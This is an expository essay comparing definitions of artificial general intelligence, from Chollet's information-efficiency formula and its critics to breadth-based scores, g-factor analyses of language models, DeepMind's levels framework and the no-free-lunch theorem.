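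Chollet wants tests whose tasks are unknown to the developers as well as to the system, because only developer-aware generalisation rules out skill that comes from built-in knowledge or from large amounts of training data. Many tests at the time did not meet this standard. Some used new levels of a video game, but the developers had the program that generated the levels and could produce as much practice material as they liked. He argues that humans do meet the standard, with evolution in the role of the developer, because people today handle situations that none of their ancestors faced.

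### Difficulty, priors and experience

To express these ideas mathematically, Chollet separates the learner from what it produces. During a training phase, the learner, which he calls the intelligent system (IS), receives situations from a task, responds to them and gets feedback. It then produces a skill program, a fixed program for that one task. An evaluation phase measures how well the skill program performs on a new series of situations. For a neural network that plays a game, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the trained network is the skill program.

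The curriculum, C, is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback during training. Skill is the average score over all possible evaluations, and the threshold θ_T is the skill level at which the examiner considers task T solved.

Chollet measures information with Kolmogorov complexity, which he writes as H. He also uses a relative version, H(a | b), the length of the shortest program that produces a from the input b. H(a | b) is close to zero if b already contains a, and about as large as H(a) if b has nothing to do with a.

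The definitions compare three things. Sol is the shortest program that reaches the threshold in evaluation. TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. IS₀ is the intelligent system as it stands before training. The developer-aware generalisation difficulty of the task is

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol)

This is the share of the solution left unexplained by the best short answer to the training cases and everything built into the system (IS₀). Chollet's formula gives this share, although his wording describes the share that those two things explain. The result lies between 0 and 1. Removing IS₀ from the formula gives the system-centric version.

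Chollet illustrates the source of difficulty with a program that has to label points on a line. In training it learns that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. One of the shortest rules that fits both is "true if the number is above zero". The evaluation then asks about −0.1, where the right answer is true, so the short rule fails. A program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would succeed, since −0.1 is closer to 0.15, but it would be longer. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future requires a longer program, so the shortest one that fits past data will often do poorly in new situations. Here he is closer to Bennett than to Legg and Hutter, who favour short hypotheses.

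Under this definition, the adding model's move from five digits to seven has a generalisation difficulty of about zero, because plain addition is probably the shortest program that fits its training data. Neural networks may still fail at it. The definition bases difficulty on the shortest programs, so it need not match what real learners find hard.

The priors of a system are the share of the solution that it contains before training:

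P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)] / H(Sol)

This share also lies between 0 and 1. Only information relevant to the task counts. A system that knows all of medieval history has almost no priors for a puzzle about coloured squares, and Chollet counts against it only the small effort of searching through what it knows.

Experience is the relevant and new information that the system receives during training, added up over the steps t of the curriculum:

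E = (1 / H(Sol)) · Σₜ [H(Sol | ISₜ) − H(Sol | ISₜ, dataₜ)]

ISₜ is the system as it stands at step t, and dataₜ consists of the situation, the response and the feedback at that step. The difference in brackets measures how much closer those data could have brought a perfect learner to the solution. Noise adds nothing because it contains no information about the solution, and repetition adds nothing once the system has absorbed the information. Situations in the evaluation phase do not count, because the skill program no longer changes. If a system keeps learning during a test, as a person may during an IQ test, Chollet treats the test as a part of training in which the feedback is blank.

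"New" here means new to the system. Suppose the solution is 1,000 bits long and a demonstration contains 200 relevant bits that the system lacks. A learner that takes in all 200 bits at the first showing has an experience of 200/1,000, or 0.2, and seeing the demonstration again adds nothing. A learner that retains none of it until the 25th showing receives the same 200 new bits each time, which adds up to 5,000 bits, or an experience of 5. Slow learners therefore accumulate more experience from the same lessons, and experience can exceed 1, unlike priors and difficulty.

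### The intelligence formula

Chollet combines these quantities into a score for a system over a scope, meaning a chosen set of tasks:

I = Avg over T in scope of [ω_T · θ_T · Σ_C p_C · GD / (P + E)]

Avg is the average over all tasks. The weight ω_T is the value the examiner places on solving task T, and it also puts scores from different tasks on a common scale. The sum runs over every curriculum C that would bring the system to the threshold θ_T, and p_C is the probability of that curriculum. If a system reaches the threshold only half the time, these probabilities add to 0.5 and its score for the task is halved. A second version of the formula replaces the threshold with the highest skill the system could reach.

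The remaining fraction divides the task's generalisation difficulty by the system's combined priors and experience. Suppose two systems learn to solve a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. Both start with priors of 0.1 and are certain to succeed, and the task's value and threshold are set to 1. The systems differ only in how much experience they need.

| | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Contribution to the score |
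|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.3 = 2.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.6 / 5.1 ≈ 0.12 |

The two systems end up equally skilled, but the fast learner's contribution is 17 times larger. The slow learner could not make up the difference on a harder task. Even at the maximum difficulty of 1, its contribution would stay below 0.2 if it still needed as much experience.

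A third system might come with most of the answer built in. Priors lower the score twice, because they add to the denominator and reduce the difficulty, which can't be more than about 1 − P. With priors of 0.95, the difficulty is at most 0.05, and the contribution is at most 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.05, even if the system needs no experience. A lookup table that contains the whole solution has a difficulty of zero and contributes nothing, but under Υ a large enough table could score close to the maximum.

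Neither P nor E includes computation. A system that tested billions of candidate programs against three examples would have no more experience than a person who studied the same three examples. Brute-force search at answer time therefore doesn't lower a system's measured intelligence, but brute-force training on similar tasks does, because it counts as either priors or experience. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that researchers could add to the definition. He left them out because he considered efficiency with information the most useful target for AI research at the time.

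### Core knowledge and fair comparison with people

The formula can in principle compare systems with different priors, since P accounts for the difference, but nobody can measure everything a person or machine knows about a task in advance. Chollet therefore recommends comparing only systems that have similar priors, can learn the same tasks and can reach the same level of skill. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience on average.

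Chollet divides human priors, which people have before they learn anything, into three kinds. Reflexes, such as a baby's grasp, are too closely tied to the human body to matter for AI. Assumptions about how to learn, such as expecting causes to precede effects, do matter, but a test should not compensate for them because they are part of the intelligence it is meant to measure. The third kind is basic knowledge about the world, which a test has to control for.

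For a list of this knowledge he turns to core knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology associated with Elizabeth Spelke. In Chollet's account, it consists of four sets of assumptions:

- Objects hold together, persist when out of sight, and affect one another only through contact.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals. If one shape follows another, an observer may take it to be chasing.
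- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, and an inside and an outside.

Psychologists have not fully settled the list of core knowledge systems. Spelke and her colleague Katherine Kinzler suggested a possible fifth system for social partners, and *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on solving Chollet's puzzles, notes that later work has raised the number to six. Some of this knowledge may not be present at birth. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes it as knowledge that all humans share and that children typically acquire before the age of four.

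A test that relied on more than core knowledge would favour whoever had the extra knowledge. English instructions would disadvantage people who do not read English and any AI not trained on English text, and an arrow would help anyone who had grown up with road signs. A machine with less than core knowledge would have to learn what an object is before starting a puzzle that a human could begin at once, while a machine with much more might already know the answer. For this reason, Chollet wrote that a test based on core knowledge should not be used on AI systems with more extensive priors. Taken literally, that would exclude today's language models, unless their pretraining counts as experience rather than as priors. In his own set of tests, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the test-taker has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids that contain no words or familiar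 symbols.

Chollet later co-founded ARC Prize, whose *ARC-AGI Series* gives a short definition based on his paper: "AGI is a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans." The foundation rejects the popular definition of AGI as the ability to automate most economically valuable work. It considers such automation a useful goal but a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can make a system skilled at work, as at chess, by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge.

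ARC Prize's short definition adds a threshold, human efficiency, that the 2019 paper does not have. Chollet wrote there that general intelligence is a matter of degree, relative to a range of tasks, and that AGI "in an absolute sense" was an unsound goal. Human efficiency is one point on his scale, and he saw no reason why machines could not go beyond it. The short definition also leaves open which skills the system has to learn, while another of ARC Prize's definitions requires it to acquire any skill that a human can.

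### Whether anyone can calculate the score

Every term in the formula depends on H, which no algorithm can compute. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), the logician and computer scientist Yuri Gurevich adds that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of H. He likes the idea of intelligence as efficient learning but finds the formal version unconvincing, and notes that Chollet proves no theorems with it.

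Upper limits on H are easy to find, but lower limits are hard to prove. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a different measure, cites Gregory Chaitin's theorem that no formal system can prove a complexity to be above a certain size. Upper limits alone are not enough to estimate difficulty, which is a ratio of H values, or priors, which depend on a difference between them. For example, if two numbers are known only to be at most 600 and at most 1,000, their ratio is still unknown.

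The choice of programming language is a problem here, as it was for Legg and Hutter. Gurevich takes a task in which the missing part of the solution is 1 bit long and the whole solution is 100 bits, so the difficulty is 0.01. In a language where every complexity is a million bits greater, the difficulty of the same task is 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1, which moves it from among the easiest possible tasks to among the hardest.

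This particular switch distorts comparisons between learners less than it distorts their scores. H(Sol) appears in the denominator of GD, P and E, so it cancels out of the fraction GD / (P + E), which leaves the missing bits divided by the bits supplied. For a 1,000-bit solution, the fast learner in the example has 600 / (100 + 200) and the slow learner has 600 / (100 + 5,000). The extra million bits are added to the 600 in both cases but cancel out of the differences in the denominators, so both scores rise sharply, but the fast learner's is still 17 times the slow learner's. Averages over many tasks are less reliable, because the change inflates scores on some tasks far more than on others. A language can also have a short command for the solution to one particular task, which would leave hardly anything to learn in that task.

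Gurevich accepts that one could in principle choose a language with as little built-in information as possible, and he does not think the approach depends on the mathematics. Chollet presents the formula as a useful guide for research and one of many valid definitions. He admitted that ARC had no measure of generalisation difficulty, and hoped to estimate that difficulty from how well people did on each task.

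ARC Prize has since used rougher substitutes. *ARC-AGI-3* measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs in an unfamiliar game, not counting reasoning that leaves the game unchanged. It treats two games as too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, two games with 300-line solutions would be too similar if a single 300-line program could solve both. These substitutes are practical, but they measure something narrower than the formula does. They support the claim that one system learned certain games more efficiently than another, but a claim about general intelligence needs a separate argument.

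### Whose tasks count

The examiner chooses the scope and the weights ω_T, and the ranking of systems can depend on those choices. Suppose one system contributes 2.0 on visual puzzles and 0.1 on negotiation, while another contributes 0.5 on both. With equal weights, the first system averages 1.05 and the second 0.5. If the examiner instead gives negotiation a weight of 1.8 and puzzles 0.2, the first system's average falls to 0.29 and the second's stays at 0.5.

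Chollet would give human tasks a high value and tasks irrelevant to human life none. Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale for every kind of agent, and from their point of view he would be confusing intelligence with resemblance to people. Chollet replies that any measure requires choosing a scope, because no learner can do well on every conceivable problem, and that human tasks are the only scope researchers currently know how to assess. He also denies that human intelligence is universal. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than if they simply went to the farthest remaining point each time.

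This reasonably justifies some human-centred scope, but not a small one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, warns that the approach may define intelligence so tightly around one class of abstract puzzle that it measures only aptitude for those puzzles. The criticism applies more to ARC than to the formula, whose scope could include cooking or law. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had yet shown that success at ARC predicted success at anything else. His main evidence was an analogy with IQ tests, which resemble ARC and predict people's performance on other mental tasks. That correlation was found in humans, who learn in roughly similar ways, and it may not hold for machines.

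When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about the definition, Valiant agreed that Chollet had a model but asked what real phenomenon it modelled, since the everyday idea of intelligence is too broad for any formula to match.

### The slow learner that can do everything

Other critics think that efficiency should not be part of the definition. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that language models can be generally intelligent even though they need far more data than a child. They compare a chess player who took ten years to become a master with one who took a single year, and conclude that the two are equally good. A reader quotes this passage in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous.

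Chollet could accept this and still rank the second player as more intelligent. The two are equally skilled at chess, but the second learned ten times faster and would probably recover sooner if the rules changed. The example is decisive only for someone who already thinks that intelligence is skill. Elisa Freschi, who quotes the passage on Daily Nous, objects that a child learns a language from so little evidence that the child must be recognising patterns, whereas a language model relies on the volume of its data. Another reader, David Duffy, agrees that children need much less data but doubts that this makes the two processes incomparable.

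The objection is harder to answer when the slow learner can do far more than the fast one. Suppose the scope contains 100 tasks of equal value, each with the difficulty and priors of the earlier example. The slow learner eventually masters all of them and scores 0.12 on each, so its average is 0.12. The fast learner scores 2.0 on each of the ten tasks it can master but fails the other 90 however long it practises, so its average is 0.2. The formula therefore ranks the fast learner higher, though many people would find it strange to call it more generally intelligent than a system that can learn every task.

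Chollet's rules for fair comparison would not allow an examiner to draw this conclusion, because the two systems cannot learn the same tasks to the same standard. But the examiner would then have no way to rank the systems under those rules. ARC Prize's definition would exclude both, the fast one for its narrow range and the slow one for its inefficiency.

The slow learner would score even lower if an examiner measured it again after it had finished learning and took its trained state as the starting point. Its priors would be close to 1 and the difficulty of every task close to 0, so it would score almost nothing on tasks it performed perfectly. Chollet intends this result, because he holds that intelligence must involve learning and adaptation. Measuring that ability would require new tasks, but no task within the human scope would be new to a system that could already do everything people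 can do.

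## General intelligence as breadth of human-level ability

Definitions based on breadth compare what a system can do with what people can do, and most of them don't specify how the system must acquire its abilities. Under these definitions, a system that could already do everything people can do would be the clearest possible case of AGI, however low its score on Chollet's formula.

### Economic value as the measure

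OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Autonomous" rules out tools that need a person to direct each step, "outperform" requires more than matching people, and "most" allows some gaps. The definition is practical because paid work covers a huge variety of tasks and employers already have ways of judging whether someone does a job well. Many jobs also involve unforeseen situations, so a system that could not generalise would probably fail at them. But where work is routine enough for a developer to cover it with training tasks, a system could meet the definition without generalising far.

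Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the phrase "economically valuable" contains a value judgement. What counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. A system could therefore start or stop counting as AGI because wages changed, even if the system itself did not. Using a fixed list of jobs and wages from a single year would solve that problem, but it would not answer Johnson's other objection, that the definition ranks productivity above care, ethical judgement and social knowledge.

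Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Definition of AGI* that economic value and general intelligence do not always go together. They cite a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered AGI to be AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and point out that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. They use the separate term "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

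A stricter economic test is whether employers would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd considers this test clearly unmet, citing Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model older than Astra. Some people reply that the models are already intelligent enough and lack only the right harness. Todd answers that some of the gaps look like missing skills, and that even if a harness were all that was missing, AGI wouldn't exist until someone built it.

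### Performance and generality as separate scales

Levels of AGI, a framework that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, gives a more formal version of Agüera y Arcas's point that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. It grades a system by comparing it with skilled adults. A "competent" system does at least as well as half of them, an "expert" system as well as 90%, a "virtuoso" as well as 99%, and a "superhuman" one better than everybody. The grade below these, "emerging", is for systems about as good as an unskilled person. A second label records whether the system reaches its grade on one kind of task or on a wide range of tasks.

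*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, describes the framework as treating intelligence as continuous and many-sided. On this view, AGI need not arrive on a single day. But placing a system on either scale requires first choosing the tasks, and several researchers have turned to psychology to make that choice.

### Why people's test scores go together

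In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He proposed that a single general ability, g, contributes to performance on all of them. Psychologists now estimate g by principal component analysis or similar methods, which find the weighted sum of test scores that best captures the differences between people.

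Suppose a researcher gives K tests and every pair of them correlates at r. The largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations is then

λ₁ = 1 + (K − 1)r

and the share of the variation that a single number can capture is λ₁/K. With ten tests and a correlation of 0.5, λ₁ is 5.5 and the share is 55%. The share in real studies of people is typically 40–60%, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. He adds that g scores from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95 with one another, and that g is a strong predictor of job performance, education and health.

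Raymond Cattell divided general ability into fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge. John Carroll later reviewed many test studies and arranged mental abilities in three layers, with g at the top, broad abilities such as Cattell's two in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. Psychologists call the combined scheme Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory.

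The correlations do not prove that g is a real thing in the mind. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that overlap between tests could produce them. If a mind consisted of 100 small, independent processes of equal importance, and each test drew on 50 of them at random, two tests would share about 25 processes and their scores would correlate at about 0.5, as if a general ability existed. Another explanation, mutualism, is that abilities strengthen one another during childhood, as reading and vocabulary do. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary that almost everyone accepts, from psychological g, a cause whose existence is still disputed.

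### The same pattern in language models

Researchers have repeated the analysis on language models, using benchmarks as the tests. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found in 2024 that one factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer's own figure is 90%, for 19 models on five benchmarks.

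All of these shares are higher than the usual human ones, but that doesn't mean the models are more generally intelligent than people. A correlation describes how test-takers differ from one another, not how able any of them is. If five lookup tables held the answers to 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of every benchmark, their scores would correlate perfectly across benchmarks and a single factor would explain all the variation, but none of the tables could answer a new question.

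Models' scores also correlate for ordinary reasons. Newer models tend to beat older ones at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell from 90% to 77%, so progress explains only part of the pattern. The models also learn from overlapping internet text, and their developers optimise for well-known benchmarks. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac concluded that the models' general factor resembles crystallised intelligence, found little evidence of fluid intelligence, and preferred the term "achievement".

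Krakauer thinks the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four later ones, including the first models trained to reason at length. He accepts that four models are too few to establish a change in structure. Some of the fall may also come from older benchmarks on which all the recent models score near the maximum, leaving little variation to explain.

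### Scoring ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They use CHC theory as a checklist of human mental abilities, rather than looking for a g factor among models.

"A Definition of AGI" scores a system on ten broad abilities, each worth ten points. It divides each broad ability into narrower ones and splits the points among them. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus get two points each. For each narrow ability, the paper describes the kind of task a person can do and gives examples, but it does not require a particular dataset. Anyone can test a system with the best material available and award the points. A system that scores all 100 points counts as AGI.

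| Broad ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving novel problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
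| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from images and sound, where GPT-4 scored zero. Both models scored zero out of four on avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as facts.

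On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues give scores only for these two models. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) judged that ordinary engineering could supply most of the missing points, but they expected long-term memory to need a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

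Using CHC theory to define AGI has a weakness because psychologists built the theory with factor analysis, which detects abilities only through differences between people's test scores. An ability that every healthy adult has to the same degree produces no such differences and so no factor, even though a machine might lack it. A checklist based on the theory could therefore omit abilities that people take for granted.

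### Where learning enters the score

The Hendrycks score measures generalisation mainly through on-the-spot reasoning, which corresponds to fluid intelligence. By definition, this involves problems that a person can't solve using only "previously learned habits, schemas, and scripts". Four of its ten points are for induction, which means discovering a rule from examples, as in the visual puzzles of the IQ test Raven's Progressive Matrices. GPT-5 received two of the four. Khoja and Hiscott suspected that it had more trouble seeing the patterns than reasoning about them, because leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the same puzzles as text.

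Adaptation is worth another 1% of the total score and can be tested with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player sorts cards without knowing the rule and is told only whether each choice was right. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation. Chollet would probably give such a task far more weight, since learning an unstated rule from a little feedback is close to what he means by intelligence.

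Long-term memory storage requires a system to retain what it learns. It might have to recall a grocery list after a delay, summarise yesterday's draft of a novel, or format a balance sheet to a standard that its user explained earlier in the week. In-context learning counts for little here if the model forgets everything when the conversation ends. Hendrycks and colleagues call the usual remedies "capability contortions". One is to feed the model an enormous record of past conversations, but this takes a lot of computation and breaks down over days or weeks of work. Brockman, by contrast, considers it a detail whether memories are stored in the weights or on a scratchpad. The two positions would be compatible if a scratchpad worked as well over months as it does over an hour.

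Twenty of the hundred points thus depend directly on handling novel problems and storing new information. A system that lacked both abilities could still reach 80%, but not 100%. The score also does not measure how much experience a system needed to acquire an ability. Two systems that learn the card-sorting rule get the same point, even if one needed a billion practice games during training and the other needed none.

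### What an average hides

Adding up the points lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would be severely limited by a form of amnesia. They compare the mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. But if the weakest ability set the score, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero, which would hide the real difference between them. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

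Burnell and colleagues, including Shane Legg, score each faculty separately instead of giving a total. Their framework has eight basic faculties (perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, knowledge of one's own thinking, and control of goal-directed behaviour) and two that combine them, problem solving and social cognition. Examiners would give the same private tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then report the percentage of people the AI beats on each faculty.

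One pattern they describe is a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties. Most people would not meet this standard, and the share who would depends on how strongly human abilities correlate. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, about one in eleven would.

The framework has no results for real systems yet, only profiles of hypothetical ones. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for attention, social cognition, self-knowledge and learning. Learning matters most for generalisation, and they want AI systems to retain new skills over time as well as acquire them within a conversation. They would also test a system together with its tools, and they accept the awkward consequence that the same model counts as more intelligent when it has a better harness.

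Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would replace the word "intelligence" with "generality". They find that scores on Chollet's ARC puzzles are a poor guide to which models people prefer to use. In their proposal, Q is a probability distribution over tasks and f_M(t) is model M's performance on task t, between 0 and 1. The model's generality is its expected performance:

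E_G(M) = E[f_M(t)], with t drawn from Q

This works without a fixed list of tasks or a hidden quantity called intelligence, but someone has to choose Q, much as Legg and Hutter needed a reference machine. If Q matches the tasks a model trained on, a high score shows only generalisation within the training distribution.

Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average is not enough, because one system might fail only trivial tasks and another only the hardest. They therefore plot success against difficulty h, giving a curve ψ(h), and measure how widely the successes spread around their mean difficulty h̄:

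S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

They take 1/S as a second measure of generality, so a narrower spread counts as more general. But the formula does not separate the two systems in their example. If difficulty runs evenly from 0 to 4, a system that solves everything up to 3 and one that solves everything from 1 upwards both have an S of 1.5. A system that solves every task has an S of about 2.3, so it counts as less general than either. The curve shows these differences, which is a reason to publish it rather than reduce it to one number.

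### Older tests and jagged abilities

After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that "AGI has arrived" with GPT-6 Astra, the AGI Society compared the model with tests researchers had proposed over the decades. They include Turing's imitation game, which requires a machine to pass for human in conversation, and the Lovelace Test, which requires it to create something its designers can't explain. For both, the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. Other tests on its list would require the model to control a robot, as in Steve Wozniak's test of making coffee in an unfamiliar house, or to do a job, as in Nils Nilsson's employment test.

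The available results for Astra are uneven. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (a set of advanced mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use), and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society also warns against adding together the abilities of different systems. A stronger internal model produced OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and Astra formalised and verified it.

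The comparison includes ten tasks from a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about what AI will be able to do at the end of 2027. They agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Some tasks test understanding of new material, such as following the plot of an unseen film or learning almost any new video game within hours. Others require reliable professional work, including legal briefs without invented cases and long programs without bugs. Three require books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.

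In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester objects that several of these tasks describe superintelligence. The scoring supports this objection, because a system that did all seven of the other tasks would still need a prize-level achievement to reach eight, and few well-educated adults could pass. Forrester also notes that Marcus helped write the Hendrycks definition, which sets a much lower bar for each ability but requires all of them.

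Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship, uses the phrase "jagged AGI" for systems that match experts at many tasks and fall well behind people at others. His working definition in One Useful Thing is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. In 2026 he tried Claude Fable 5.2, a new Anthropic model, on a small keyboard that had no public programming instructions he knew of. From a single request, it worked out how to control the lights and knob and wrote six games. When he asked for original research, it chose a good question and found the data, but the paper grew to 182 pages because it answered every criticism with another analysis and cut nothing. It also did not preregister the study, though he had asked it to. Mollick calls the result "almost" AGI. The keyboard test is some evidence that the model can generalise to an unfamiliar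 device, though similar devices may well have appeared in its training data.

### Training for the list

Once a list of abilities is published, developers can train a model to be skilled at each item if they have enough data. Hendrycks and colleagues try to prevent this by scoring tasks rather than datasets, and they advise examiners to reword questions or use new ones to counter contamination. Burnell and colleagues want secret test items, independent checks and several formats for each ability.

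These precautions work better against memorised answers than against practice. A developer who expects a card-sorting test could generate millions of games with different rules and train a model on them. The examiner's secret game would then be new to the model, but the developer would have anticipated that kind of problem, so the test would fall short of Chollet's developer-aware standard. Someone who defines AGI by breadth can reply that a model able to win every new game does have the ability, just as a person who practised does. That reply is sound for the abilities the definition lists, but it doesn't show that the model has the unlisted abilities that "general" was also supposed to cover.

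Dhar and colleagues would keep adding tasks as new uses emerge, so there would be no final list to train for. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales similarly says in Information Age that the "G" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. Tasks invented after a model's training ends would be the strongest evidence if they differ in kind from earlier ones.

### Cognitive and physical tasks

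Most of these definitions leave out physical abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Mollick's definition covers only tasks done on a computer. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot but leave touch and smell for later versions, while noting that both could help a system meant for cooking or manufacturing.

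The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell questions whether cognitive tasks can be separated from physical ones in this way. If people understand objects partly by handling them, a system without a body may lack some of that understanding even when it answers questions on a screen. A person can lose the use of their limbs and remain just as intelligent, but most such people have already spent years acting in the world, so their example doesn't show that thought could develop without movement.

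Some evidence comes from IntPhys 2, a test in which a model watches a video and judges whether the events are physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott reported in 2025 that the best models did only slightly better than chance. The test doesn't require a body, so the models failed at understanding, not motor control. This result fits Mitchell's objection, but a lack of suitable training video could also explain it, and Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to bring large improvements. If a model reached human level on such videos without ever controlling a robot, that would show that at least this part of physical understanding can develop from observation alone.

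## The view that no intelligence is general

Definitions based on breadth use people as the standard of generality. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, rejected that standard on a podcast, arguing that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him saying that the concept "makes absolutely no sense". If he is right, a machine that matched every human ability would still be a specialist, and AGI would be the wrong name for it. The main mathematical support for his position is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996.

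### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose there are four kinds of mushroom, with a red or brown cap and a plain or ringed stem. A teacher tells a learner that both brown kinds are edible and that the red kind with a plain stem is poisonous. The learner must then judge the red kind with a ringed stem, which it has never seen.

Two learners form different rules that both fit the three known cases. One concludes that red caps mean poison, so it calls the fourth kind poisonous. The other concludes that only a red cap with a plain stem means poison, so it calls the fourth kind edible.

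There are 16 ways to label four kinds of mushroom as edible or poisonous. Two of them agree with the teacher's three labels, and they differ only on the fourth kind. The learner's answer for that kind is right under one labeling and wrong under the other. The same is true for any other three labels the teacher could give, so every learner is right about the fourth kind exactly half the time, averaged over all 16 labelings. Guessing at random doesn't change this, because a learner that answers "poisonous" with probability q has an average success rate of (q + (1 − q))/2 = 1/2.

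The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives the general version. If every labeling is equally likely, the chance of error on any unseen input is one half. A learner that has seen at most half of the possible inputs should therefore expect to mislabel at least a quarter of all inputs. More training data reduces the number of unseen inputs but does not improve the learner's guesses about those that remain.

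The theorem counts only errors outside the training set. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that this excludes a learner's ability to reproduce its training data. Otherwise, a learner that remembered the three known mushrooms would score better than one that forgot them, although neither would have any information about the fourth.

Across all possible histories, learners have the same spread of results as well as the same average. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) considers predictions of one of two outcomes on each of three days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible ways of predicting each day from the days before it. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. So predicting that tomorrow will be like today has the same overall record as predicting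 the opposite.

A learner can therefore beat chance only if some labelings are more likely than others and its assumptions, called its inductive bias, favour the likely ones. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) points out that for every situation in which a classifier does well, there is an inverse one in which it does badly. The learner that distrusts red caps, for example, does well where colour indicates poison and badly where colour is misleading.

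### How specialised people are

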